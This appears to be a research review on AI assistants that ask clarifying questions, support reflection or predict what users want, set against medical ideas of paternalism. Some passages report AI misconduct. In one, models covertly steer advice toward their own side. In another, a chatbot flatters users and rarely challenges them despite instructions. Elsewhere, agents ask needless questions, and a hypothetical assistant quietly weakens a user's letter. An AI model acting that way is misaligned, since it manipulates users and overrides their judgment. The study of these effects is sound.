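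The adaptive chatbot sorts a user's thoughts into three categories. *Internal* thoughts are about feelings and values, *external* ones about practical limits, facts and other people, and *experiential* ones about what has happened before to the user or people she knows. Each category k gets a score:

S_k = number of thoughts + number of elaborations

Suppose the woman with the job offer writes that she would feel guilty about leaving her father and that she dreads another year in her present job. She gives two details about the guilt, so her internal score is 2 + 2 = 4. She adds that the salary is higher and gives the amount, for an external score of 1 + 1 = 2. She mentions no past experience, so her experiential score is 0. The chatbot would broaden her thinking by asking whether she has been through anything similar. It would deepen her thinking by picking a thought with little detail,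 such as the dread, and asking her to say more. It switches between the two at random and drops thoughts she has shown little interest in developing.

The baseline chatbot ran on the same language model, and its prompt told it to pursue the same goals, but it kept no scores. The two chatbots compared as follows:

| | Adaptive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Users who agreed it helped them integrate head, heart and gut | 72% | 44% |
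| Users who agreed it helped them elaborate their thoughts | 72% | 79% |
| Language in the conversation | Analytical, emotional and intuitive words at similar levels | Mostly analytical words |

The difference in the second row could easily be chance. The baseline chatbot moved everyone toward analytical thinking, including people whose first notes had been very emotional. With the adaptive chatbot, people who had started out emotional or intuitive mostly stayed that way while adding other kinds of thinking.

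These results show that the adaptive chatbot changed the conversation, but they largely reflect the questions it asked. One scripted question asked what the user's heart wanted, so users would naturally reply with more emotional words and agree that the chatbot had asked about their hearts. The word count treated past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, but people asked about past experiences will naturally use the past tense. Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that word counts capture how people express themselves, not the underlying process. Their claim that instructions alone can't replace a running record of the user's thoughts goes too far, because they tested only one small model, and a stronger one might follow the same instructions better.

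Ten of the 128 participants complained that the chatbot only asked questions, or said they had expected advice. The researchers suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, but worry that early advice could weaken people's control over important decisions.

### Asking why a gap is there

People sometimes have a reason for saying little about a topic. The woman may barely mention the salary because she has already decided that money won't settle the matter. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) tested a version of the chatbot that asked about a gap before trying to fill it. Whenever it would have switched topics, it paused, described the pattern it had detected, and asked whether the user recognized it, why it might be there, and what she wanted to explore next.

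With 62 people facing major decisions, this happened 232 times. Users recognized the pattern in 89% of cases, but their explanations varied. In 28% of cases, they said they had deliberately focused on what mattered most. In 20% they described a personal tendency, such as rationalizing bad feelings, and in 14% they named an emotion, such as guilt. In 7% they couldn't say. In one group of 19 cases that looked alike to the chatbot, users gave eight different kinds of explanation. In 54.7% of all cases, users chose something other than what the chatbot would have done on its own.

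This is good evidence that a chatbot shouldn't treat silence on a topic as a mistake. When users in the study continued the conversation, 74.4% of their choices moved away from the category they had dwelt on most, not much more than the two-thirds expected if they had chosen at random among the three categories. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot that switched topics silently, so it can't show that pausing improved anyone's thinking. Users may also have made up their explanations when asked.

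### Turning reflection into a model of the person

The system that Blair and colleagues tested with apple-picking agents and self-driving cars had a further purpose. It turned each person's reflection into a personal *reward model*, a program that scores an AI agent's behavior by that person's standards. After the conversation about which features mattered, the language model looked for the scenario it was least sure how the person would judge, using this measure:

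uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the system gave a scenario a 55% chance of being "respectful" and a 45% chance of being "disrespectful", the uncertainty score was 0.9. With chances of 95% and 5%, the score would be 0.1. The system asked the person about the most uncertain scenario, then used the whole conversation to judge new ones.

The reward models were right 68% of the time about the apple pickers and 65% about the cars. People differed a great deal in what they meant by "respectful", and only one pair of participants out of 21 used exactly the same set of features.

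In the car study, plain labels worked better than reflection for learning someone's standards when there were enough of them. A simple neural network trained on 30 scenarios a person had labeled was right 79% of the time. The reflective system used only six examples, so conversation saved people some labeling. With the apple pickers, though, 30 labels gave only 59% accuracy.

In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise or expand their idea of respect. They labeled the test scenarios after talking with the system, so it may have done better than the one that only collected comments partly because it had helped form the standards it was predicting.

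### Reflecting before a discussion

A larger experiment measured what people did after reflecting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before a discussion in groups of three. The topics were facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), and federal funding for public broadcasting.

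Participants spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot, writing answers to reflection questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot and the written questions covered the same topics: what participants thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral.

A language model then scored the quality of the discussions, including how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. At 0.31, about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the middle video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start.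 Groups that had written alone did not score detectably higher than groups that had watched the video.

Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did (d = 0.14), as one would expect if they had mainly rehearsed their own side. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether the chatbot steered people. During the seven minutes, 30% of people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, opinions in all three groups had moved in the same direction and by about the same amount (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. A chatbot with less neutral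 instructions might behave quite differently.

The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues found its scores reliable when they compared them with those of another model and with human judgments of 108 messages. The results also may not apply to personal decisions, because the participants were discussing public policy with strangers. Doing that well requires taking the other side seriously, but someone with a job offer eventually has to stop weighing both sides and decide.

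### What happens after the conversation

None of these experiments recorded what people decided about their own lives or whether they regretted it. Part of the difficulty, as *Why This and Not That?* explains, is that the results of a major decision may take months or years to appear.

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. But *Who's in Charge?* describes the same work as a randomized trial that found no lasting benefit to well-being.

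The closest thing to a long-term test of reflection support is a trial by Soh and colleagues, which followed up with participants after one month. Young adults spent four days on a career program in which they chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Half did this with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, 224 people finished.

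Those who had talked to the chatbot ended the program slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than those who had used the form. They also had a weaker sense of purpose, but they were more flexible about their careers and were exploring a wider range of them a month later. Both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so the chatbot users hadn't simply written less.

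To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analyzed all 17,930 messages in the conversations. The chatbot mostly followed rules that are easy to check. For example, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit. But it ignored rules about its manner. In the larger study, it was instructed to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to ask gently challenging questions, yet it praised people in 52% of its messages (about a third, excluding brief openers such as "Great") and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants were never challenged. The chatbot had challenged people about as rarely in the earlier study, when its instructions didn't mention challenges.

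Telling an assistant to raise the strongest opposing consideration is therefore not enough to make it do so. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but someone has to read the conversations to find out, because users won't notice when the assistant leaves an objection out.

The chatbot's praise had no detectable link to how people fared, but those it pressed more often to decide reported more doubt at the end. In one paraphrased exchange, the chatbot asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work best. The participant said a combination of both. The chatbot praised this answer, then asked which one she would realistically try first. The form asked for each decision only once and accepted whatever the person wrote.

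The demands may have caused the doubt, since people tend to hold a choice less firmly when they feel pushed into it. But the chatbot also asked again when people hesitated, so people already struggling with a decision would have received more demands. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for how doubtful people were at the start, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a person can become doubtful during the program for other reasons.

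It is also unclear whether the extra doubt was bad for them. The program was supposed to help people commit to a career path, and by that standard the form did better. But someone who discovers in time that she doesn't want to be an accountant has gained something, even though the questionnaires would record a loss of commitment. Only people's later choices, and what they think of those choices, could show whether the doubt helped or harmed them.

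Nepal and colleagues recommend that a chatbot limit how often it asks for a decision and accept it when someone declines to make one. An assistant could easily do this for the job letter. It would ask once whether she has decided and, if she says she'd rather think about it, offer to draft a short note asking the employer for more time.

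## How do questions burden and influence the people who answer them?

Someone who answers a question has to stop what she is doing, read the question, work out what it means and reply. Sometimes she also has to decide something she had no view on. These burdens are fairly easy to measure. Answering may also change what she does afterwards, how she sees herself, or how carefully she reads the assistant's reply, and these effects are harder to measure.

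### Good and poor questions in web search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look up topics such as the city of Bellevue, Washington, on a page modeled on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Some saw questions above the search results. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five answers to click on. A poor one was about what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

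| Questions shown | Time per task | Correct results found | Correct results per minute | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 seconds | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Good ones only | 90 seconds | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.65 |
| Poor ones only | 69 seconds | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| One for every search, including poor ones | 102 seconds | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.17 |

People who got good questions spent 23 seconds longer per task than people who got none, and found about one more correct result. People who got a question with every search spent the longest and found correct results most slowly. Those who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, although they lost hardly any time. Sessions varied so much that none of the differences from the group without questions in time or correct results was statistically significant. But *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues,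 2023) similarly concluded that good questions improved people's searches and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. People may therefore do better with no question than with a mediocre one.

An early poor question also seems to lower satisfaction even when a later one is good. In the study with 89 people, satisfaction averaged 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 3.33 when it followed another good one.

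These people could ignore a question and go on searching. They clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones. A chatbot that waits for a reply doesn't let its user skip the question, so its poor questions are probably more of a nuisance. Experts and pilot participants had also rated the study's questions in advance, whereas a real assistant has to judge for itself which questions are good.

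People tolerate more questions in some tasks than in others. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, found that people searching for a product would answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but not many more. In the image experiment of October 2026, people answered fewer than five before choosing to stop. Some of the product searchers' answers were also wrong. A wrong answer takes effort to give and makes the result worse, and an assistant that relies on it may do worse than one that guessed.

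### How often coding agents stop to ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share logs of their work with coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after roughly 46% of their prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Better questions might have prevented some of these problems, but not those where the agent understood the request and wrote code that didn't run.

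Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find a much lower rate of clarification requests than Anthropic had reported. The developers they studied are early adopters who publish their work, and may not be typical.

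Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to clarify a vague request in only 13%. An experienced programmer may be glad to choose between two kinds of database, but a beginner may have no preference and pick one because the agent is waiting. Anthropic concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

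The timing of questions matters more as agents work for longer. If someone leaves an agent running over lunch and it stops after two minutes to ask about a file name, they lose most of an hour. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before writing any code with agents that could also ask as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With another model, it was 29 and three. So more tasks succeeded under the less disruptive schedule. This may be because the agents were bad at fitting late answers into code they had already written, in which case the advantage could shrink as agents improve.

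### Who finds questions hardest

A question that takes one person five seconds may take another a minute. Someone answering in her second language may need more time, and she may settle for a vaguer answer than she would give in her first. A person in a hurry may click on the first option.

People who are ill have less energy for answering questions, and the questions can upset them. The guidance paper *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who didn't. A patient may still need to think about those consequences before choosing a treatment, but an assistant that asks about them only to complete a profile would frighten her for little benefit.

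Experiments on clarifying questions provide little evidence about any of these groups. All 89 people in the web search study had signed up to do online studies for money, and 82 were native English speakers. The burden on other people is probably higher than the published figures.

### Making questions easier to answer

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to leave out questions that don't matter. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, checks each possible question before asking it and uses each answer to decide what to ask next or whether to stop. Agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method, which asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, asks many unnecessary ones. With all four agents tested, *CONTRA* had the best combined score for asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

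An assistant can also make each question easier to answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* mentions a design tool that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because they demand different amounts of effort. Clicking "warm" or "formal" is easier than describing the tone of a letter, especially for someone who doesn't write English easily.

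An editable draft spares the user from answering questions in advance, but she has to check it, which can be a lot of work. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, only 59% of agent-written code survived into the versions that users saved. A one-page letter with a highlighted gap for the start date is much quicker to check than a thousand lines of code.

Users have fewer questions to answer if a system remembers their earlier answers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that can ask its owner a question and wait for the answer, for example before touching something personal. The robot stores settled answers as standing preferences so that it doesn't have to ask again.

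But an assistant can apply a remembered answer where it doesn't belong. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) warns that stored preferences can silently remove information a user needs for a decision. A woman who asked for short replies on a busy Monday may not want one on Thursday, when she asks what happens to her pension if she changes jobs. In the same study, two judges looked for assumptions about the user that were stated in neither the question nor the stored memory. With a neutral memory, both judges found such assumptions in at most 3% of answers. In three other conditions, including one where the memory held only the user's traits, they found them in 34% to 58% of answers from a DeepSeek model and 14% to 33% of answers from a Gemini model. An assistant can safely remember the woman's notice period, but if it relies on a memory that she is "torn about moving", it should say so, since she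 may have made up her mind.

### Accepting faulty answers after being asked

A question can make people less careful even when it is quick, relevant and welcome. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, finding an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half the participants got an AI assistant's answer immediately, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

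Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. For example, participants choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. It gave one benefit and one drawback of each option. Its answer then had a paragraph on each part, following the participant's choices on the two parts it had asked about. For anything it hadn't asked about, the program picked a preference at random.

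Every participant made three decisions. One of the three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the participant could fit herself, as she had wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could spot the fault by comparing the answer with them.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
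|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions were also less likely to point out the fault (30% compared with 38%) and to say afterwards that they had noticed it (40% compared with 50%), but these two differences could be due to chance. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They seem to have felt that this task was taken care of.

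Participants who got questions accepted more faulty answers mainly when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers but 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere, close to the 39% accepted by people who got no questions. If the assistant had asked a participant how she wanted the lock installed, she was less likely to check when it would arrive.

Questions raised the acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. Participants thus became more accepting in general, but not noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad. Whether this does harm depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were faulty, far more than people would tolerate in a real product. Suppose only 10 answers in 100 are faulty and the acceptance rates stay the same. People who were asked questions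 would then accept about 14 more correct answers and about one more faulty one. That is worthwhile if the faulty answer leads to a late delivery, but not if it leads to a patient being given a drug they are allergic to. People might also check even less after a long run of correct answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. People who answered them also got a more personal answer, because the assistant used what they had said. They may have relaxed because they felt heard, because the answer suited them, or both. Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require a group that gets equally personal answers without being asked anything. Participants may also have read faster because the questions had already made them familiar with the topic, though this wouldn't by itself explain why they accepted more faults in the topics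 they had discussed.

The participants were experienced at online studies, spoke English as their first language, and mostly said that they often check details when using AI. None of them would have to use the earbuds or live in the apartment. Both groups might have read more carefully if real money had been at stake. But other kinds of fault can be even harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, only six spotted a broken requirement and one spotted a factual error.

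Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering them was extra effort. A developer who relied only on these usual measures of satisfaction and burden would conclude that the questions were a clear improvement.

### Does asking about an intention change what people do?

Psychologists have long suspected that asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it. They call this the *question–behavior effect*. In one study, researchers asked some students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of those students reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who hadn't been asked.

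Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. If half of people would have gone for a health check anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60%. The estimate fell to 0.15 when the researchers allowed for unpublished studies with disappointing results.

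The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than outside them (0.17), and it faded with time. It was also larger when researchers asked people to predict what they would do (0.29) than when they asked what people intended (0.12). For buying and other consumer choices it was 0.34. Questions about risky or undesirable behavior had no clear effect on average. However, Wilding, Conner and colleagues report in *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies* that asking 302 people about snacks led them to eat more snacks, both healthy and unhealthy.

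Other researchers think these figures are too high. In a commentary on the 2015 review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that it included studies without random assignment and did not formally assess each study's risk of bias. The 2015 review found an effect of 0.29 for health behavior, while their own review of randomized trials found 0.09.

The newest estimate is lower still, at 0.06, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 52%. It comes from *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), which combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 people. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, covering 59,000 people, the effect was −0.02, or effectively zero. In the other 37 it was 0.09. This difference suggests that selective reporting produced at least part of the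 effect.

There is no good reason to fear that a single question about someone's plans will change her conduct much. But the large registered trials mostly tested questionnaires about things like cancer screening and measured behavior months later. An assistant that asks "Are you planning to buy one this week?" and then shows a button for buying it is more like the laboratory studies, where people could act at once. Those studies found larger effects but are less reliable, so the size of the effect in a conversation with an assistant is unknown. They also measured whether people did something, not which option they chose when torn between two.

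### Leading questions and missing options

The wording of a question can influence the answer even if asking has no effect on conduct. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on an AI interviewer, describes three ways in which a question can lead the person answering it. It can bring in new content, contain a presupposition, or imply a judgment of the answer. An assistant talking to the woman with the job offer could do all three:

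- "Would a company car change your mind?" brings in something she hadn't been considering.
- "What worries you most about leaving your father?" presupposes that she is worried, and that going means leaving him.
- "Have you really thought about what this would do to him?" implies that a caring daughter would say no.

She can reject each of these assumptions, but she first has to notice it and then contradict an assistant that is trying to help her.

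Questions can also lead people without sounding slanted. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to shift the preferences people state when they compare two paths through a task. The research team proposed several wordings and voted on which would do this best, choosing "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Both sound like ordinary ways to ask which path is better, but a person could reasonably choose a different path for each, because answering the second means ignoring what happens later.

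There is little good evidence on how far rewording a question shifts people's answers to an AI system. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that equivalent wordings moved average ratings by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but it tested only two pairs of wordings on 15 people. It also reports that only about 13% of them shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. The experiments on question order and wording with hundreds of philosophers are much stronger evidence that such effects exist.

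The options a question offers can also influence the answer. "Would you like to start in March or April?" is easy to answer, but it leaves out "I haven't decided to start at all". The two-option questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had the same limit, since a participant who wanted something else could only pick the nearer option. The assistant would then have recorded a preference she didn't hold, and her click would have seemed to confirm it. Adding "neither" or "I don't mind" takes almost no effort for the user to deal with, and it lets the assistant learn when she has no view on what it asked.

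### AI portraits of people's values

An assistant can tell people what their values are, as well as ask about their preferences. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) had people chat for a month with a chatbot called Day. A language model then inferred each person's values from the conversations, and each person filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire. Participants saw the two results side by side as charts and could read the model's reasons for each score.

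The model's scores were within one point of the person's own on 64% of items. Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's portrait to the one based on their own answers, some for good reasons. One realized she had misread questions that the model had interpreted correctly, and another said her answers reflected a Korean habit of choosing something in the middle.

Others found the model's reasons so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. Several noticed at the time that they were deferring to the model. One thought it might have detected what she really believed rather than what she wanted to believe, which raised the worry that an AI could talk people into positions they don't hold.

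With 20 people and no follow-up, the study can't show how common this is or whether the new self-image lasted. Fifteen of the 20 didn't prefer the AI's version. A person may also prefer a portrait that isn't accurate. But this influence is a problem for any assistant that checks its predictions by showing them to the user. If she agrees, either the prediction was right or she has adopted it. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for products that exploit this by using the memory and personal attention that make an assistant feel helpful to persuade the user.

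### Is silent prediction any less of an influence?

A defender of questions can reply that an assistant that never asks also influences people, and that they are less likely to notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found evidence of such influence in six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers first forced each model to take a side on questions such as whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, then posed the same question as a user who was on the plane and deciding what to do. Each model covertly steered its advice toward the side it had taken, which the user would have no reason to suspect.

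The unstated assumptions in *Remembered as Brief* are similar. If an assistant assumes that a user is anxious and leaves out an alarming option, she can't object, because she doesn't know the option exists. If it asks whether she wants to hear about risky options, she at least learns that some exist.

But silent guesses and questions influence different things. A guess changes what the user receives and may leave her wish unchanged, so she can still compare the two. A question can change the wish itself or how closely she checks the result, and she may not notice the effect even though she sees the question. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the people who weren't asked anything spent longer reading answers and accepted fewer faulty ones, even though the program had guessed all their preferences at random. The participants who checked less didn't report more trust in the assistant.

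Silent guessing may lose its advantage as predictions improve. If people in that experiment relaxed because the answer suited them, a silent guess that suited them equally well would relax them too, and they would have no exchange to look back on when something went wrong. If they relaxed because they had been asked, an accurate silent guess would leave them more alert than questions would. The experiment had no group that received personal answers without being asked questions, and adding one would settle this. The reply is therefore right that an assistant can't avoid influencing people by keeping quiet, but it gives no reason to think questions are harmless.

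### Safeguards

Asking only clearly useful questions is the best-supported safeguard, and it also reduces the burden on users. The web search studies suggest that a system should usually drop a question whose quality is uncertain.

Several other measures make people more critical of an AI's answers. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts to stop and think reduced people's reliance on bad advice, although people liked systems with these prompts less. In others, questions that made people reason about an AI's claims helped them spot flawed ones, and links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. People also relied less on a model when its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person. Explanations are a poor safeguard by comparison, because they can make people accept both right and wrong recommendations.

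A safeguard has to address the specific problem. Source links were available throughout the smart lock experiment, but they couldn't reveal the problem because the answer reported the delivery time accurately. Participants needed to compare that time with their own deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should recheck the user's requirements in exactly the parts of the answer it has asked about, because she is least likely to look there. It could also tell her what it has and hasn't checked: "I chose a lock you can fit yourself. I haven't confirmed that it will arrive this week." They haven't tested either idea, but the first adds no work for the user.

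Developers can audit their systems for leading questions. *SparkMe* had a language model rate questions from its own AI interviewer and from an earlier one. The model gave the lowest rating to only two questions from *SparkMe*'s interviewer and three from the earlier one. This is encouraging, but *SparkMe* merged the top three of five grades, so the audit could have missed slightly leading questions. Auditing questions one at a time also can't detect a one-sided series of neutral questions, such as five about the woman's father and none about her work.

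Asking people to check an answer adds back some of the burden that good questions remove. An assistant should save such prompts for mistakes that would be serious or hard to undo. It can let someone buy earbuds without asking them to check, but it should ask them to read the start date and salary before it sends their letter accepting a job.

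## Is asking less paternalistic than predicting?

Questions and silent guesses both influence people, but many would still say that asking is more respectful. *Paternalism* means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for her own good, and an assistant that acts on what it thinks a user would want after reflection seems to do exactly that. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistant that acts on a predicted considered wish puts its theory of the user in place of her own judgment.
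2. She can't easily contest that theory.
3. Asking returns the judgment to her.
4. So asking respects her autonomy, meaning her authority over her own life, better than predicting does.

### Whose judgment does a prediction replace?

The first premise is clearly true of the assistant that quietly weakens a letter accepting a job because it predicts that a wiser version of the user would hesitate. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* describes a paternalistic doctor who reasons in much the same way, assuming that the patient will eventually be thankful for his decision even if she wouldn't agree to it now. Better prediction could make that assumption more accurate, but the patient still wouldn't have made the decision herself.

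The premise that a prediction replaces the user's present judgment is false if she has handed the decision over. A user who says "pick whichever font you think I'd like" has used her judgment to leave the font to the assistant. The premise is also false if the assistant only fills in something she has already settled, such as a start date from an earlier message, or if the person is an unconscious patient, who has no present judgment to replace.

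The premise also raises the question of whose interests the theory serves. The relatives interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. An AI assistant run by a shop could likewise conclude that the shop's customers would, on reflection, want the more expensive coat.

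### Can the user contest it?

If the assistant shows a user its prediction, she can say it is wrong. When the prediction is about what she wants now, her answer usually settles the matter. An assistant that predicts she wants an aisle seat has to accept her correction when she says she'd like the window.

A prediction about her considered wish is harder to refute, because it concerns what she would say after more thought. If she insists that she wants the job, an assistant that trusts its prediction can treat her insistence as the impulse it was trying to correct, and it will give her objection less weight the more confident it is.

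This problem already arises with the P4, the personalized predictor, in the case of the man who is afraid of needles. Earp and colleagues recommend following his deeper values instead of his fear, which may be reasonable when he is unconscious. If he were awake and refusing, the same reasoning would override his right to refuse. A California court in 1986, quoted by Emanuel and Emanuel, called that right "basic and fundamental" and said it requires no one's approval.

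How easily people can object also depends on how others use the prediction. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for their original predictor, the PPP. Doctors and relatives could use it as an aid to discussion, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. An assistant in the third role would refuse to write the acceptance until the user gave it a compelling reason to think its prediction contradicted her values.

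A prediction may be hard to resist even when it is only an aid to discussion. Earp and colleagues discuss critics who fear that families will feel they should go along with a number, and that relatives who disagree with it will face a heavier burden of proof. They reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons, and that having to explain a disagreement might reveal that a relative is thinking of her own wishes or of money. This is a good reply when a relative speaks for someone else, but a person speaking for herself shouldn't have to prove what she wants.

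### Four ways for a doctor to involve a patient

Asking the user leaves the judgment with her only if the rest of the conversation does too. Emanuel and Emanuel compare their paternalistic doctor with three others. The *informative* doctor supplies facts and carries out the patient's choice, the *interpretive* doctor helps the patient work out what she values, and the *deliberative* doctor also argues that some values are better than others.

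They imagine all four advising a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She is recently divorced and has gone back to work to support herself. The main uncertainty is whether to have chemotherapy, whose benefit for patients like her was unclear in the early 1990s.

| Doctor | Assumption about her values | Meaning of autonomy | Advice on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
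| Paternalistic | They are objective, and the doctor shares them | Agreeing, now or later | Have it, because a few hard months are worth the possible extra years |
| Informative | They are fixed, and she knows them | Control over the decision | The studies conflict, and she can join a trial if she wants |
| Interpretive | They are unclear and may conflict | Understanding herself | Skip it, because she has too much else to deal with |
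| Deliberative | Discussion can develop and change them | Moral self-development | Join a trial, for the excellent care and to help future patients |

The interpretive and deliberative doctors both talk with the patient about what she values, yet they recommend different things. So knowing that a doctor or an assistant asked isn't enough to tell whether they were paternalistic.

A clarifying question fits the informative model. The assistant assumes the user knows whether she wants the job, asks her, and writes the letter. Emanuel and Emanuel think this model misunderstands autonomy, because people are often unsure what they want and can reflect on their desires and change them. The user may want the job but wish she didn't, and an assistant that simply records her answer doesn't help her with that.

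Reflection support is closer to the interpretive model, which has a different weakness. The interpretive doctor tells the patient that her wishes seem to conflict, offers "a perspective that fits your position", and then asks, "Do I understand you?" He has predicted her considered wish and asked her to confirm it. Emanuel and Emanuel warn that doctors with little time or skill may impose their own values while claiming to express the patient's, and that a patient overwhelmed by illness may accept those values too easily. Asking can then become paternalistic without the doctor or the patient noticing.

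The deliberative doctor openly tries to persuade the patient. Emanuel and Emanuel consider this the ideal and deny that it is disguised paternalism, because persuading someone differs from imposing a decision on her. They cite Plato's contrast between a doctor who gives slaves brusque orders and one who treats free people only after persuading them. In some ways, a patient can contest the deliberative doctor's advice more easily than the interpretive doctor's. He presents the recommendation as his own ("I think you should"), gives his reasons, and mentions that he isn't involved in the trial, whereas the interpretive doctor tells her what she seems to want ("it sounds to me as if you want").

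Emanuel and Emanuel's defense of persuasion doesn't transfer easily to an assistant. It relies partly on patients choosing doctors for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who doesn't order every available test. Few people choose an assistant this way. Emanuel and Emanuel also restrict the doctor to values connected with health. An assistant that argued for family over career would have no such limit and would be taking sides on how the user should live.

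Edelman and colleagues argue that even a neutral questioner relies on some theory of what people care about, because the questioner has to choose what to ask. Asking leaves the final judgment to the user, but the questioner still influences which considerations she has in mind when she makes it.

### Making people choose when they would rather not

Another objection is that some people don't want to make the judgment themselves. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic. People may want someone else to choose because they are busy, know too little, worry that they are biased, or find the question painful. They may also want to avoid responsibility or regret if the result is bad. An institution that makes them choose because it thinks choosing is good for them overrides their wish not to.

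In a shorter version of the argument, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein distinguishes several ways to require a choice. A government can punish people who don't choose, as Australia punishes people who don't vote. More often, people have to choose before they can get something else. A car rental company might require customers to decide about insurance, which is closely connected to renting a car. A government might require people to decide about organ donation before they can get a driver's license, though the two are much less closely connected.

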